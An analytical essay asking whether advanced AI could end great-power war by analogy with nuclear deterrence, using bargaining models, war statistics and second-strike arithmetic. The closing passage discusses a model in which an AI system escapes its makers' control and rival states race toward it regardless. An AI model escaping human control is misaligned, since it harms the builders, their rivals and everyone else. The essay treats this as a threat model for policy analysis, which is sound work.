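# Could Transformative AI End Great-Power War? The Nuclear-Deterrence Analogy and Its Limits

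## The question and the argument, step by step

A great power is a state with the military and economic means to fight any other state on its own. A great-power war is sustained, direct fighting between the armed forces of such states, as in the two world wars. Wars that great powers fight through allies or clients do not count, so American arms for Ukraine do not make its war with Russia a great-power war. Many strategists think nuclear weapons ended great-power war, because two states that can destroy each other have nothing to gain by fighting. Some now ask whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do the same, or do it more thoroughly.

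People often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use the comparison, traces its appeal to the precedent of a technology that forced strategists to rethink war while the whole world was at risk. The review also notes the most obvious difference, that a nuclear warhead is a weapon while AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

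Writers on the subject often conflate several terms for advanced AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and military power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, though *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires it to match the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. "Transformative" describes AI's effects, while "AGI" and "superintelligence" describe its abilities, so AI can be transformative without being AGI, or the reverse. A system that excelled at finding software flaws and designing missiles but was poor at everything else might transform war without being AGI. And AGI might take years to change an army because, as sceptics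 cited by Rendall and colleagues point out, even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

In late 2026, public AI models are rapidly getting better at AI research, and their abilities are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI evaluator METR. Training by trial and error has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Models do worse at tasks that require judgement. When METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). AI also speeds up its own development. Progress at Anthropic, a leading American developer, was roughly twice as fast as before, according to METR's *Independent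 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### The argument in five premises

The case for an AI peace by analogy with the nuclear one goes like this.

1. Great powers have not fought a major direct war since nuclear weapons spread among them. The wording matters, since American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, before China had the bomb. What historians and statisticians dispute is how much a few quiet decades prove.
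2. Nuclear weapons are the main reason for that peace. Trade, the memory of 1945 and American power are rival explanations, and the premise fails if they did most of the work.
3. Nuclear weapons worked by making war unwinnable. The question here is which of their features had that effect, and whether AI shares them.
4. Advanced AI could have a similar or larger effect. Several questions bear on this: whether nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI, whether AI favours attackers or defenders, whether it would steady leaders in a crisis, and whether it would let rivals check each other's promises.
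5. So advanced AI could end great-power war. Even with the other premises granted, the world has to get there without a war on the way, which depends on how states react to the fear of falling behind, to threats of sabotage, and to a rival's attempt at dominance.

The weakest part of the argument is the word "effect" in premise 4. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. That may well be right, but such a change could lead to more war or less. The conclusion also doesn't depend on the nuclear history. Someone who thinks trade, rather than nuclear weapons, kept the peace after 1945 can still believe that AI will prevent wars through a different mechanism.

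### Deterrence and the secure second strike

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. A state can do this by denial, persuading the rival that an attack would fail, or by punishment, persuading it that even a successful attack would bring unbearable retaliation. Nuclear deterrence between great powers relies on punishment, since no state has a defence that could stop a large missile attack. A threat deters a rival only if the rival knows about it and believes it.

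A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing the enemy's best attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers provide it because they are very hard for an enemy to find all at once. A state without it has a reason to fire first in a crisis, while it still can, and its rival knows this. When both sides have it, each can destroy the other no matter who strikes first, a condition called mutual vulnerability. This is the basis of the Cold War principle, recounted in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), that neither side could win a nuclear war and so neither should start one.

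### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

"Unwinnable" needs a more exact meaning, because states have fought many wars from which neither side gained. The usual tool is the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal both sides would have preferred. The political scientist James Fearon gave the model its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because fighting destroys lives and wealth, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. Fearon's starting question was why they fail to do so.

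Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, say a province. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A, so A will accept any share above 50. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so B will concede up to 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. Fearon called this interval the bargaining range, and its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs. In this example, A's greater strength only moves the range in A's favour and does not cause a war.

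Now let the two disagree about the odds. A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, so it expects 70 from a war and demands at least 70. B puts A's chance at 0.5, expects 40 for itself, and concedes at most 60. No deal exists. In general, write *p* for A's estimate of its own chance, *q* for B's estimate of A's chance, and *a* and *b* for each side's costs as a fraction of the prize. A deal that both prefer to war exists only if

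*p* − *q* < *a* + *b*.

In the example the disagreement is 0.3 and the costs add up to 0.2, so bargaining fails.

The inequality also helps with premise 3. Two estimates of a probability can differ by at most 1, so once the combined cost of a war exceeds the value of the prize, disagreement about who would win cannot rule out every deal. If each side's cost rises from 10 to 60 while the clashing estimates above stay the same, A would settle for 20, and B would give up the entire province rather than fight. A nuclear war would cost far more. But at such costs A would also rather lose everything than fight, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which of them backs down. That depends on who seems readier to run the risk, so a nuclear peace can still contain frightening crises.

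Fearon's result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide the prize. He thought the last assumption was usually safe, because states can add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. He also set aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy a war's benefits while others bear its burdens, though he considered the second kind very important in practice. For rational states, he found two main reasons why bargaining fails.

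One is private information that states have an incentive to misrepresent. Two rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate of the odds, so a lasting disagreement means that at least one knows something the other does not. They could resolve it by talking, but a state may get better terms by exaggerating its strength, and may lose the war by revealing its plans. In Fearon's example, the Russo-Japanese War, Russian leaders were almost certain early in 1904 that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service, and it knew how much recent reforms had improved its army, which most Europeans underrated. When the estimates differ by nearly 0.5, there is room for a deal only if the two sides' combined losses from war would equal at least about half the value of what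 is at stake.

The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will be stronger later and nothing will then stop it from breaking its word. Even if both governments agree on today's odds and a fair split is available, the declining side has reason to fight now. Powell (2006) traced several such breakdowns, including those over first-strike advantages and over territory that affects future strength, to large and rapid shifts in power. Many people expect advanced AI to cause rapid shifts in power, which is why the commitment problem comes up so often in writing about AI.

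### Four routes to an AI peace, and the main worry

Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, examined each part of the bargaining model and concluded that AI could push them in different directions. If drones spare both sides' soldiers, the costs of war fall. Halving the costs in the first example shrinks the range from 50–70 to 55–65, so a smaller disagreement is enough to close it. If AI makes armies better at destroying each other, the costs rise and the range widens. A secret AI capability makes a state stronger, but the state cannot reveal it without inviting countermeasures, so its rival continues to underestimate the state's strength. An argument that AI will bring peace therefore has to specify a mechanism, and the literature offers four.

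A new mutual threat would make aggression more dangerous for the attacker, as nuclear weapons did. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist in relative peace. Under another proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

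Better information would narrow the gap between *p* and *q*. Sarah Kreps makes this case in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). She thinks the danger lies in the years before AGI, when no government knows what its rivals have. She suggests that governments could use AGI itself to simulate how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a round of sanctions, and so start a crisis with similar expectations. Kreps assumes that rivals can observe each other's progress through signs such as published evaluations and the size of computing facilities. Her argument depends heavily on that assumption, but a state that is ahead or behind has the same motives for hiding it that Japan had in 1904. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise lists the difficulty of seeing when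 a rival has crossed a threshold among the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

Solving the commitment problem requires promises that rivals can check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers security devices attached to AI chips that would let a state prove it was keeping to agreed limits. These devices might support a guarantee that no state's AI work will upset the overall balance of power, or a narrower guarantee that it will not undermine any state's nuclear deterrent even if the balance shifts.

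One side's dominance would end great-power war by leaving a single great power. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), those who think this possible expect AI to produce weapons that could disable a rival's means of retaliation. A lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others, and keep doing so, is called a decisive strategic advantage. In the bargaining model, this outcome is peaceful. If both sides agree that A would win with probability 0.95, A accepts nothing under 85, and B gives up everything rather than fight. But a state that foresees having to surrender may prefer to fight while its odds are better. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is attainable, since its holder would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a bearable level. They add that a rival's belief in such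 an advantage could be enough to cause preventive war, meaning war begun now for fear of being weaker later.

The main worry about all four routes is that AI may undermine the present peace before it can support a new one. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* makes this argument most directly. Faster research could weaken second-strike capabilities and give some states large leads over others. The tools that might compensate, such as AI arms inspectors or an AI arbiter for treaties, have to be both capable and trusted, and the essay forecasts that the risks will rise first. There is good reason to expect that order, because a navy can adopt a better system for hunting submarines without anyone else's consent, whereas an arbiter between two rivals is useless until both accept it.

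Opinion is far from settled on whether faster AI competition makes great-power war more or less likely, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls the effect "genuinely open". The answer depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to take something by force compared with holding it, and partly on whether racing ends in war or in stable deterrence.

Even if it is an open question whether AI would raise or lower the risk of nuclear war, the uncertainty itself can be dangerous. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that if AI is as likely to cut the yearly risk tenfold as to raise it tenfold, the gamble is a bad one, because the risk is already low. If the yearly risk were 0.5 per cent, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, the good outcome would lower it to 0.05 per cent and the bad one would raise it to 5 per cent. The average would be about 2.5 per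 cent, five times the starting level. This matters more to someone who firmly believes premises 1 to 3, because if nuclear weapons already keep the great powers from fighting, there is little war left for AI to prevent, while it could still upset a long peace.

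## Whether nuclear weapons ended great-power war

The last war between great powers, in Korea, ended in July 1953. The 73 years since then make up most of the "long peace," as the historian John Lewis Gaddis called it in 1986. Premise 1 is that this peace is real, and premise 2 is that nuclear weapons are mostly responsible for it. Several cases since 1945 fit these premises awkwardly, and statisticians disagree about whether a peace of this length is statistically meaningful.

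### Korea, the Ussuri, Kargil and May 2025

In the autumn of 1950 Chinese troops attacked an American-led army in North Korea, and the two sides fought for almost three years. The Correlates of War project, the standard academic list of wars since 1816, counts about 910,000 battle deaths. Premise 1 doesn't cover Korea because China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, though its Soviet ally had tested a bomb in 1949. But the war is a counterexample to the stronger claim that a great-power war can't happen if one side has nuclear weapons. Soviet pilots also fought American pilots over Korea, so two nuclear powers did fight directly, though on a small scale, and both governments kept quiet about it.

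The nearest thing to an exception came in March 1969, when Soviet and Chinese soldiers fought over Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri river that Russians call Damansky. Fighting broke out again on the Central Asian border in August. Both states were nuclear-armed great powers. Estimates of the dead vary widely, but the clashes stayed below the thousand battle deaths that researchers usually require to call a conflict a war. Soviet officials hinted at strikes on China's nuclear sites, and Beijing agreed to talks that autumn. Supporters of premise 2 can argue that fear of nuclear war led China to negotiate, while sceptics can reply that China's own small arsenal prevented neither the clashes nor the threats.

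India and Pakistan provide the other two cases. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India took more than two months to drive them out, and by most counts over a thousand people died. Neither country was a great power in the sense used here, so premise 1 still holds, but the conflict showed that two nuclear states can fight a war. India kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, argues that nuclear deterrence best explains why the fighting did not become a full-scale war. American pressure on Pakistan to withdraw and India's wish to keep foreign sympathy probably helped as well.

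The fighting of May 2025 was shorter but reached much further. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-run Kashmir, India fired missiles into Pakistan on 7 May. The two countries then exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. India hit targets in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, and an air base close to the army's headquarters. Each government put its own losses in the dozens. The episode is hard to call a failure of deterrence, since both sides stopped within four days, or a great success, since each was willing to bombard a nuclear-armed neighbour.

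Nuclear states may also fight through others. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, expanded the usual data to include indirect conflicts and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in them. This doesn't contradict premise 1, but some of the violence may have shifted to indirect conflicts.

### Why a long quiet spell proves little

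The computer scientist Aaron Clauset has made the best-known case that the long peace could be due to chance. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses the Correlates of War project's list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Their battle deaths range from 1,000 to the 16.6 million of the Second World War. Clauset called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, one every 2.7 years, but only five began from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years.

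Clauset then simulated a world in which the odds of large wars never change. He kept the years in which the 95 wars began, gave each war a size drawn at random from the real list of sizes, and repeated this many times. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. He estimated that the present pattern would have to last roughly another hundred years before chance became an implausible explanation. An earlier version of his estimate was 100 to 140 years, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2018). Even if no large war occurred anywhere after 2003, the time needed would be only a few decades shorter.

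The wait is so long because the sizes of wars have a heavy tail, meaning that most wars are small and a very few are so big that they dominate the total. Clauset illustrates this with heights. If American heights followed such a pattern with the same average as today, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people one at a time could go years without finding a giant and still not know whether the giants had died out.

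A period without a world war is only weak evidence that the danger has fallen. As a rough calculation, suppose that each new war, civil wars included, has a 0.6 per cent chance of growing to the size of the First World War, which is about the rate up to 1945. Then there is a 30 per cent chance that 200 wars in a row will all stay smaller than that. If the danger had vanished, the chance would be 100 per cent, so 200 wars without a world war favour "the danger is gone" over "nothing has changed" by only a little more than three to one. If the danger had halved, the chance would be 55 per cent, and the evidence for a change would be worth less than two to one.

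Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar view from a much longer record. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 dead, including civil wars and mass killings by some dictatorships. Conflicts that killed at least five million people were 93 years apart on average, but individual gaps differed from that figure by an average of 114 years. At this rate, there is about an even chance of going sixty years without such a conflict. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data supported neither the presence nor the absence of a structural change.

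However, a test that covers two thousand years can easily miss a recent change. If you toss a fair coin 500 times, then switch to a coin that lands heads only 30 per cent of the time and toss it 65 times, you should expect about 270 heads. A fair coin throughout would give about 282. A gap of that size is well within ordinary luck, so the total alone would probably not reveal the change.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined how often states use force, whatever the death toll. In a summary of his book *Only the Dead* for the blog The Page 99 Test (2019), he wrote that the rate had risen more than it had fallen over two centuries. The one clear drop came at the end of the Cold War. According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, he also found that any apparent decline in the deadliness of war lay within normal variation. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that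 violence has declined, objected in National Geographic that Braumoeller's count lumps "trivial shots across the bow" together with real wars. Braumoeller treats each clash as having some chance of becoming a huge war, but Pinker thinks that firing cruise missiles at Sudan in 1998 carried far less risk of escalation than invading Iraq in 2003.

Pinker's objection matters a great deal for premise 2. If nuclear weapons work mainly by stopping clashes from escalating, nuclear states could clash as often as before and never fight a major war, and Braumoeller's measure would show no improvement. Braumoeller's starting point also makes the past look more peaceful than it was. The Correlates of War project recognises only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, because it requires diplomatic missions from Britain and France. Europe was unusually calm then, after two decades of war against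 revolutionary and Napoleonic France. Comparing that Europe with the whole world after 1945 biases the result against finding a decline.

### The case that something did change

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) got a different answer from the same 95 wars in *Statistical sightings of better angels*. They modelled all the battle-death figures instead of only the extreme ones, and their best estimate of when the pattern changed was 1950. In an earlier analysis on a University of Oslo blog, Hjort found that the median war killed 11,808 people in battle before 1945 and 5,330 afterwards. Among wars with more than 7,061 deaths, he found the clearest break in February 1965, as the Vietnam War escalated. His estimates imply that a war that had passed 7,061 deaths had about a 1 in 23 chance of reaching seven million if it began before that date, and about a 1 in 600 chance if it began later.

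Hjort calculated that a difference this large would arise by luck only 0.7 per cent of the time. That figure makes the result look stronger than it is, because he had first picked the date that gave the sharpest contrast. A more general test that assumed no date could not rule out that nothing had changed. Hjort also told Apollon, the university's research magazine, that the break might have come in 1945, with the Korean War, or at the end of the Vietnam War. Because the date is so uncertain, it can't help much with premise 2. A break in 1945 would fit the first atomic bombs, and one in the mid-1960s would fit the time when both superpowers could count on being able to retaliate. A break around 1950 would also fit the founding of NATO and the start of European integration.

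The case for change is stronger when battle deaths are measured relative to world population, because Hjort found a significant fall in that ratio. Clauset objects that this measure assumes every person on Earth adds equally to the violence, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. And because the world's population has grown so much, dividing by it makes almost any steady series appear to decline. Deaths per head are the right measure of a person's risk of dying in war but a poor measure of how willing governments are to fight, which is what the nuclear argument is about.

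The choice of break year matters about as much. A broader list, which includes civil wars and more states outside Europe, has 362 wars that began by the end of 1945 and 212 that began later. Relative to world population, the three deadliest are all in the earlier group. If nothing had changed, there would be a 17 per cent chance that none of the later wars matched them. If the break is moved to 1950, the last phase of the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War count as early, and the earlier group contains the eight deadliest wars. The chance that no later war would match those eight is between 1 and 2 per cent. Much of the evidence for a more peaceful world thus depends on whether these two wars count as early or late, and one of them, the Korean War, is the most recent war between great powers.

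### Counting only great-power wars

All these tests include wars between minor states, which nuclear weapons in Washington and Moscow might do little to prevent. Clauset notes that peace among the European powers may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, so that the global figures stayed level. Counting only the wars that premise 1 is about is more direct, although there are very few of them.

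By the usual count, great powers fought each other seven times between 1815 and 1945: in the Crimea, in the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 over Italy and Germany, in the Russo-Japanese War and in the two world wars. That is about one war every 19 years, and the longest gap, from Waterloo to the Crimea, lasted about 39 years. If wars had continued at this rate, the chance of 73 years without one would be about 2 per cent. The chance is much higher if only the biggest wars count. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, Braumoeller gave the historical average as one or two such wars per century and thought that another 70 to 75 years would have to pass without one before anyone could be confident of a change. At two per century, the chance of a 73-year gap is 23 per cent.

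The definition used here includes the shorter wars of the nineteenth century, so the 2 per cent is the more relevant figure. It still overstates the case for a change a little. Four of the seven wars fell within 17 years, so they did not occur at random. There were also fewer great powers after 1945, so fewer pairs could have fought. Even so, it is hard to conclude from the list that nothing changed.

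The same reasoning gives a rough forecast. It starts with 65 per cent confidence that the yearly risk of a great-power war is still 2 per cent, and 35 per cent confidence that it has fallen by four-fifths, to 0.4 per cent. After the 73 quiet years since Korea, those figures become about 36 and 64 per cent, and the chance of a great-power war by 2100 is about 45 per cent. Starting with as little as 40 per cent or as much as 80 per cent confidence in the higher risk gives answers between 34 and 54 per cent. Even if the long peace is genuine and the lower risk is certain, the chance is still about a quarter, which is alarming. These estimates are based only on the historical record and leave out Taiwan, Ukraine and new weapons.

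### Comparing pairs of states

Even a clear drop in 1945 would not show what caused it, so political scientists have compared pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, estimated that war was some 2.7 million times less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but more likely when only one did. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, redid the analysis with other methods and found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war. In an article about the replication, Bell and Miller (2013) attributed the earlier figure to a computational error that inflated the effect by a factor of several million.

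Estimates like that tend to appear when one group in the data has no wars at all. An infinitely strong effect then fits the data best, so the software returns some huge number when it stops searching. Researchers can limit the estimate by adding an assumption about how large an effect could plausibly be. But when the data contain almost no wars, that assumption largely determines the result.

The choice of comparison matters even more. Since 1949 the nine nuclear states have accumulated roughly 1,500 pair-years (one pair of states over one year) and, on the usual lists, have fought one war with each other, at Kargil. The world now has some 18,000 pairs of states, and a new war between states has begun about every two years, or one per 35,000 pair-years. Compared with that rate, nuclear pairs look more than twenty times as warlike. Compared with the great powers of 1815 to 1945, which fought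 roughly one war per 300 pair-years, they look about a fifth as warlike. Neither comparison is quite fair, because most pairs in the world, such as Bolivia and Chad, have neither the means nor a reason to fight, while many nuclear pairs, such as Britain and France, are allies.

Statisticians try to correct for this by controlling for distance, power and past disputes, but the result depends on how they do it. Bell and Miller point out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other, since most of them are far apart and a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous anyway. They also accept that nuclear weapons may deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest. A 2023 reanalysis of their data, which allowed more for lasting differences between pairs of states, did find a deterrent effect. I would not put much weight on any of these estimates, because one war more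 or less can change the answer.

### What else might have kept the peace

The political scientist John Mueller thinks the great powers would have stayed at peace without the bomb. In 1990 he wrote that war was "apparently becoming obsolete, at least in the developed world" (quoted in Spagat 2023, *The Decline of Conventional War*). On this view, people in rich countries came to reject major war much as their ancestors had come to reject duelling, and the Second World War convinced the remaining doubters. Mueller can point to the many rich states without nuclear weapons that have also stopped fighting each other. But people drew much the same lesson from the First World War, and the peace that followed lasted only 21 years because a few governments had not learned it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also fits his view badly. A developed state began a large war of conquest, yet Russia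 and NATO still avoided fighting each other directly.

Trade can't explain why the Cold War never became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union, since the two hardly traded. Nor did heavy trade among the European powers prevent war in 1914. The statistical evidence is mixed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-ran an earlier study of trade and armed disputes with actual wars as the outcome, and the effect of trade disappeared. The evidence for democracy is stronger, because democracies very rarely fight each other. This helps explain the peace between France and Germany, but the Soviet Union was not a democracy, and neither China nor Russia is one today.

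American preponderance is a good explanation for the peace among great powers in the two decades after 1991, when no other state could hope to win a war against the United States. It works less well for the Cold War, when the Soviet army in Europe could match any opponent. American alliances removed some possible wars, though, by protecting West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build great-power forces of their own.

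Gaddis only partly supports premise 2. He listed nuclear weapons among several causes of the long peace, along with the simplicity of a world with two main powers, the distance between them and the satellites that let each watch the other. Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, two theorists of international politics, thought nuclear weapons mattered more. Waltz argued that leaders start conventional wars because they can hope to win quickly with few losses, and that nuclear weapons make this hope absurd. Jervis replied to Mueller that the damage from a conventional war is uncertain and may fall mostly on the loser, while a nuclear war could destroy both sides within hours. If Waltz and Jervis are right, leaders' caution does not depend on people who remember 1945.

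*Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) reviews four books that challenge this theory, which scholars call the nuclear revolution. The books all argue that nuclear states have kept competing hard for arms and influence, which they would hardly do if mutual deterrence had made them safe. This is a serious objection to the idea that the bomb made states relax, but a weaker objection to premise 2, because states can compete fiercely for decades without fighting a war.

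### Luck in 1962 and 1983

Near misses complicate every explanation for the absence of great-power war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more.

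If the chance of war was one in three in 1962, Kennedy's lower figure, and one in ten in 1983, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance of avoiding war both times was 60 per cent. Kennedy may have overestimated the risk, since he and Khrushchev were both looking hard for a way out, and he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. But the 1962 crisis was itself about nuclear weapons. They may have made leaders more careful while also creating new dangers, and a few decades without disaster can't show which effect was larger.

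### How much credence premise 2 deserves

Premise 1 is true of the past, and the closest call came in 1969. The underlying risk of great-power war has probably fallen as well. The global statistics don't settle this, but a gap between great-power wars almost twice as long as any other since 1815 is hard to attribute to luck alone. Of the possible causes, nuclear weapons best fit the pairs of states that matter most. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile and heavily armed, traded little and disputed Berlin, yet they never went to war with each other. But nuclear weapons, the two-power system and the memory of the Second World War all arrived at about the same time, so no statistical method can cleanly separate their effects.

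Premise 2 as worded, that nuclear weapons are the main reason for the peace, has a probability of perhaps 60 per cent. The weaker claim, that they made great-power war substantially less likely, has a higher probability, perhaps 80 to 85 per cent. The comparison with AI needs only the weaker claim, since a technology can contribute a great deal to peace without being its main cause.

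## What makes nuclear weapons deter, and which of those features AI shares

Nuclear weapons probably made great-power war less likely, but not just because they were terrifying. War broke out in 1939 even though armies already had poison gas and many people expected the fighting to open with air raids that would wreck whole cities. The atomic bomb differed from earlier weapons in a combination of features, and AI can keep the peace in the same way only if it shares the ones that matter.

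### Hurting an enemy without beating its army

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. A state uses brute force to take or hold something regardless of what its enemy chooses. It uses the power to hurt to influence that choice, by threatening pain the enemy can avoid by giving in.

Before 1945, a state usually had to win militarily before it could do much harm to an enemy's people. In the First World War, the German army could not reach most French civilians without first breaking the Allied armies. In the Second World War, bombers and rockets could fly over the front, but with conventional explosives they did too little damage to decide the war in Europe. With nuclear weapons, Schelling wrote, "victory is no longer a prerequisite for hurting the enemy," and winning battles no longer protects the victor's own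 cities.

He put less weight on the amount of destruction. By August 1945 the United States could have killed most of Japan's people with ordinary bombs, blockade and disease, but only through a long, deliberate campaign. Nuclear weapons can kill on that scale in hours, which leaves leaders no time to count their losses and negotiate, as the governments of 1914 could have done after the first few months of the war.

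Nuclear weapons can devastate a country without first defeating its army, and AI shares this feature in part. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. An attacker could also reach the payments system without fighting an army, and the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, considers an all-out attack on that system one of the quickest ways to throw the United States into chaos.

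AGI may bring new ways to hurt a population, but these add little for a state that already has nuclear weapons. As James Fearon points out in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, nuclear weapons can already hurt a population almost without limit. And most military uses of AI are brute force. During the war with Iran in 2026, the Pentagon reported strikes on more than 2,000 targets in four days, and its officers used AI software to help find them. Ferguson suspects that press reports exaggerated AI's contribution. Even if they didn't, such software makes an army better at beating another army, which is the kind of strength nuclear weapons made less decisive.

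### A harm that everyone can picture

A threat works only if the victim can foresee the harm. Leaders who know no physics can picture what one warhead would do to their capital, because they have seen photographs of Hiroshima. Two governments that disagree about most other things therefore have similar ideas of how destructive a nuclear war would be. In the bargaining model, there is room for a deal when both sides expect a war to be very destructive.

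The harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack is hard to estimate, even for the attacker, because it depends on which machines still have the flaw it exploits, what backups exist and how quickly engineers can repair the damage. Demonstrating the threat also tends to weaken it. If a state shuts down part of a rival's power grid as a warning, it shows the rival where to look for the flaw, whereas a nuclear test does not help the rival stop the state's other bombs.

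Uncertainty might also deter. Fearon suggests that commanders who suspect hidden intrusions in their systems will lose confidence in any complicated operation, and that this could be a mild force for peace if both sides are about equally exposed. The effect does seem mild, because a leader who fears that his trucks may not get their orders has much less reason to postpone an invasion than one who expects to lose his capital.

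### Retaliation that survives a first strike

Schelling pointed out that two gunfighters in a Western town can each kill the other, but only the slower one dies. Nuclear weapons could likewise be ideal for starting a war if a surprise attack destroyed the enemy's means of shooting back. Deterrence therefore depends largely on each side being able to retaliate after an attack.

Let *V* be the value of what the attacker would gain, π the chance that its first strike disarms the rival completely, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of the attack itself. If waiting is worth zero, the attack pays only when

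π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0,

which means that the prize must exceed

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives this threshold for a nuclear first strike. With *D* = 100 and *I* = 1, the prize must be worth more than about 12 if the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, 102 if the chance is 50 per cent, and 910 if it is 10 per cent. If 100 represents the loss of the attacker's main cities, no province or island is worth a strike with even a 50 per cent chance of success.

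The formula also shows why a state that wants to deter does better to hide its missiles than to build bigger ones. Suppose the rival makes its retaliation ten times as destructive, raising *D* to 1,000. At π = 0.9, the threshold rises from 12 to 112. But if the attacker then raises π to 0.99, the threshold drops back to 11.

Setting the value of waiting at zero assumes that peace will last if the leader does not attack. In a crisis he may doubt that. If he sees a 40 per cent chance that the rival is about to strike and do damage of 100, the expected damage from waiting is 40, and the threshold at even odds falls from 102 to 22. Strategists call an attack made for this reason pre-emptive. Pre-emption is the main danger when both sides' forces are vulnerable, because each side knows that the other is making the same calculation.

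AI itself provides a poor second strike, whether or not it could raise π by helping to find submarines and mobile missiles. Advanced AI runs in large data centres that stay in one place and draw enough electricity to be easy to find. A government could hide copies of a trained model on a few disks, but without the chips to run them at scale, it would have little to retaliate with.

A deeper difference in Tan's model of a race to AGI is that the catastrophe, a system escaping its makers' control, harms both the state that built the system and its rival. Let π now be the chance that the system is safe. A state that holds back while its rival goes ahead faces the same danger anyway, so the danger does not affect the choice between going first and going second. If the winner takes everything, a state goes ahead when the prize is worth more than *I*/π. At even odds this threshold is 2, compared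 with 102 in the nuclear case, and it does not rise with the size of the catastrophe. For any prize worth between 2 and 102, which Tan calls the "suicide region", a state goes ahead even though it expects a net loss from doing so.

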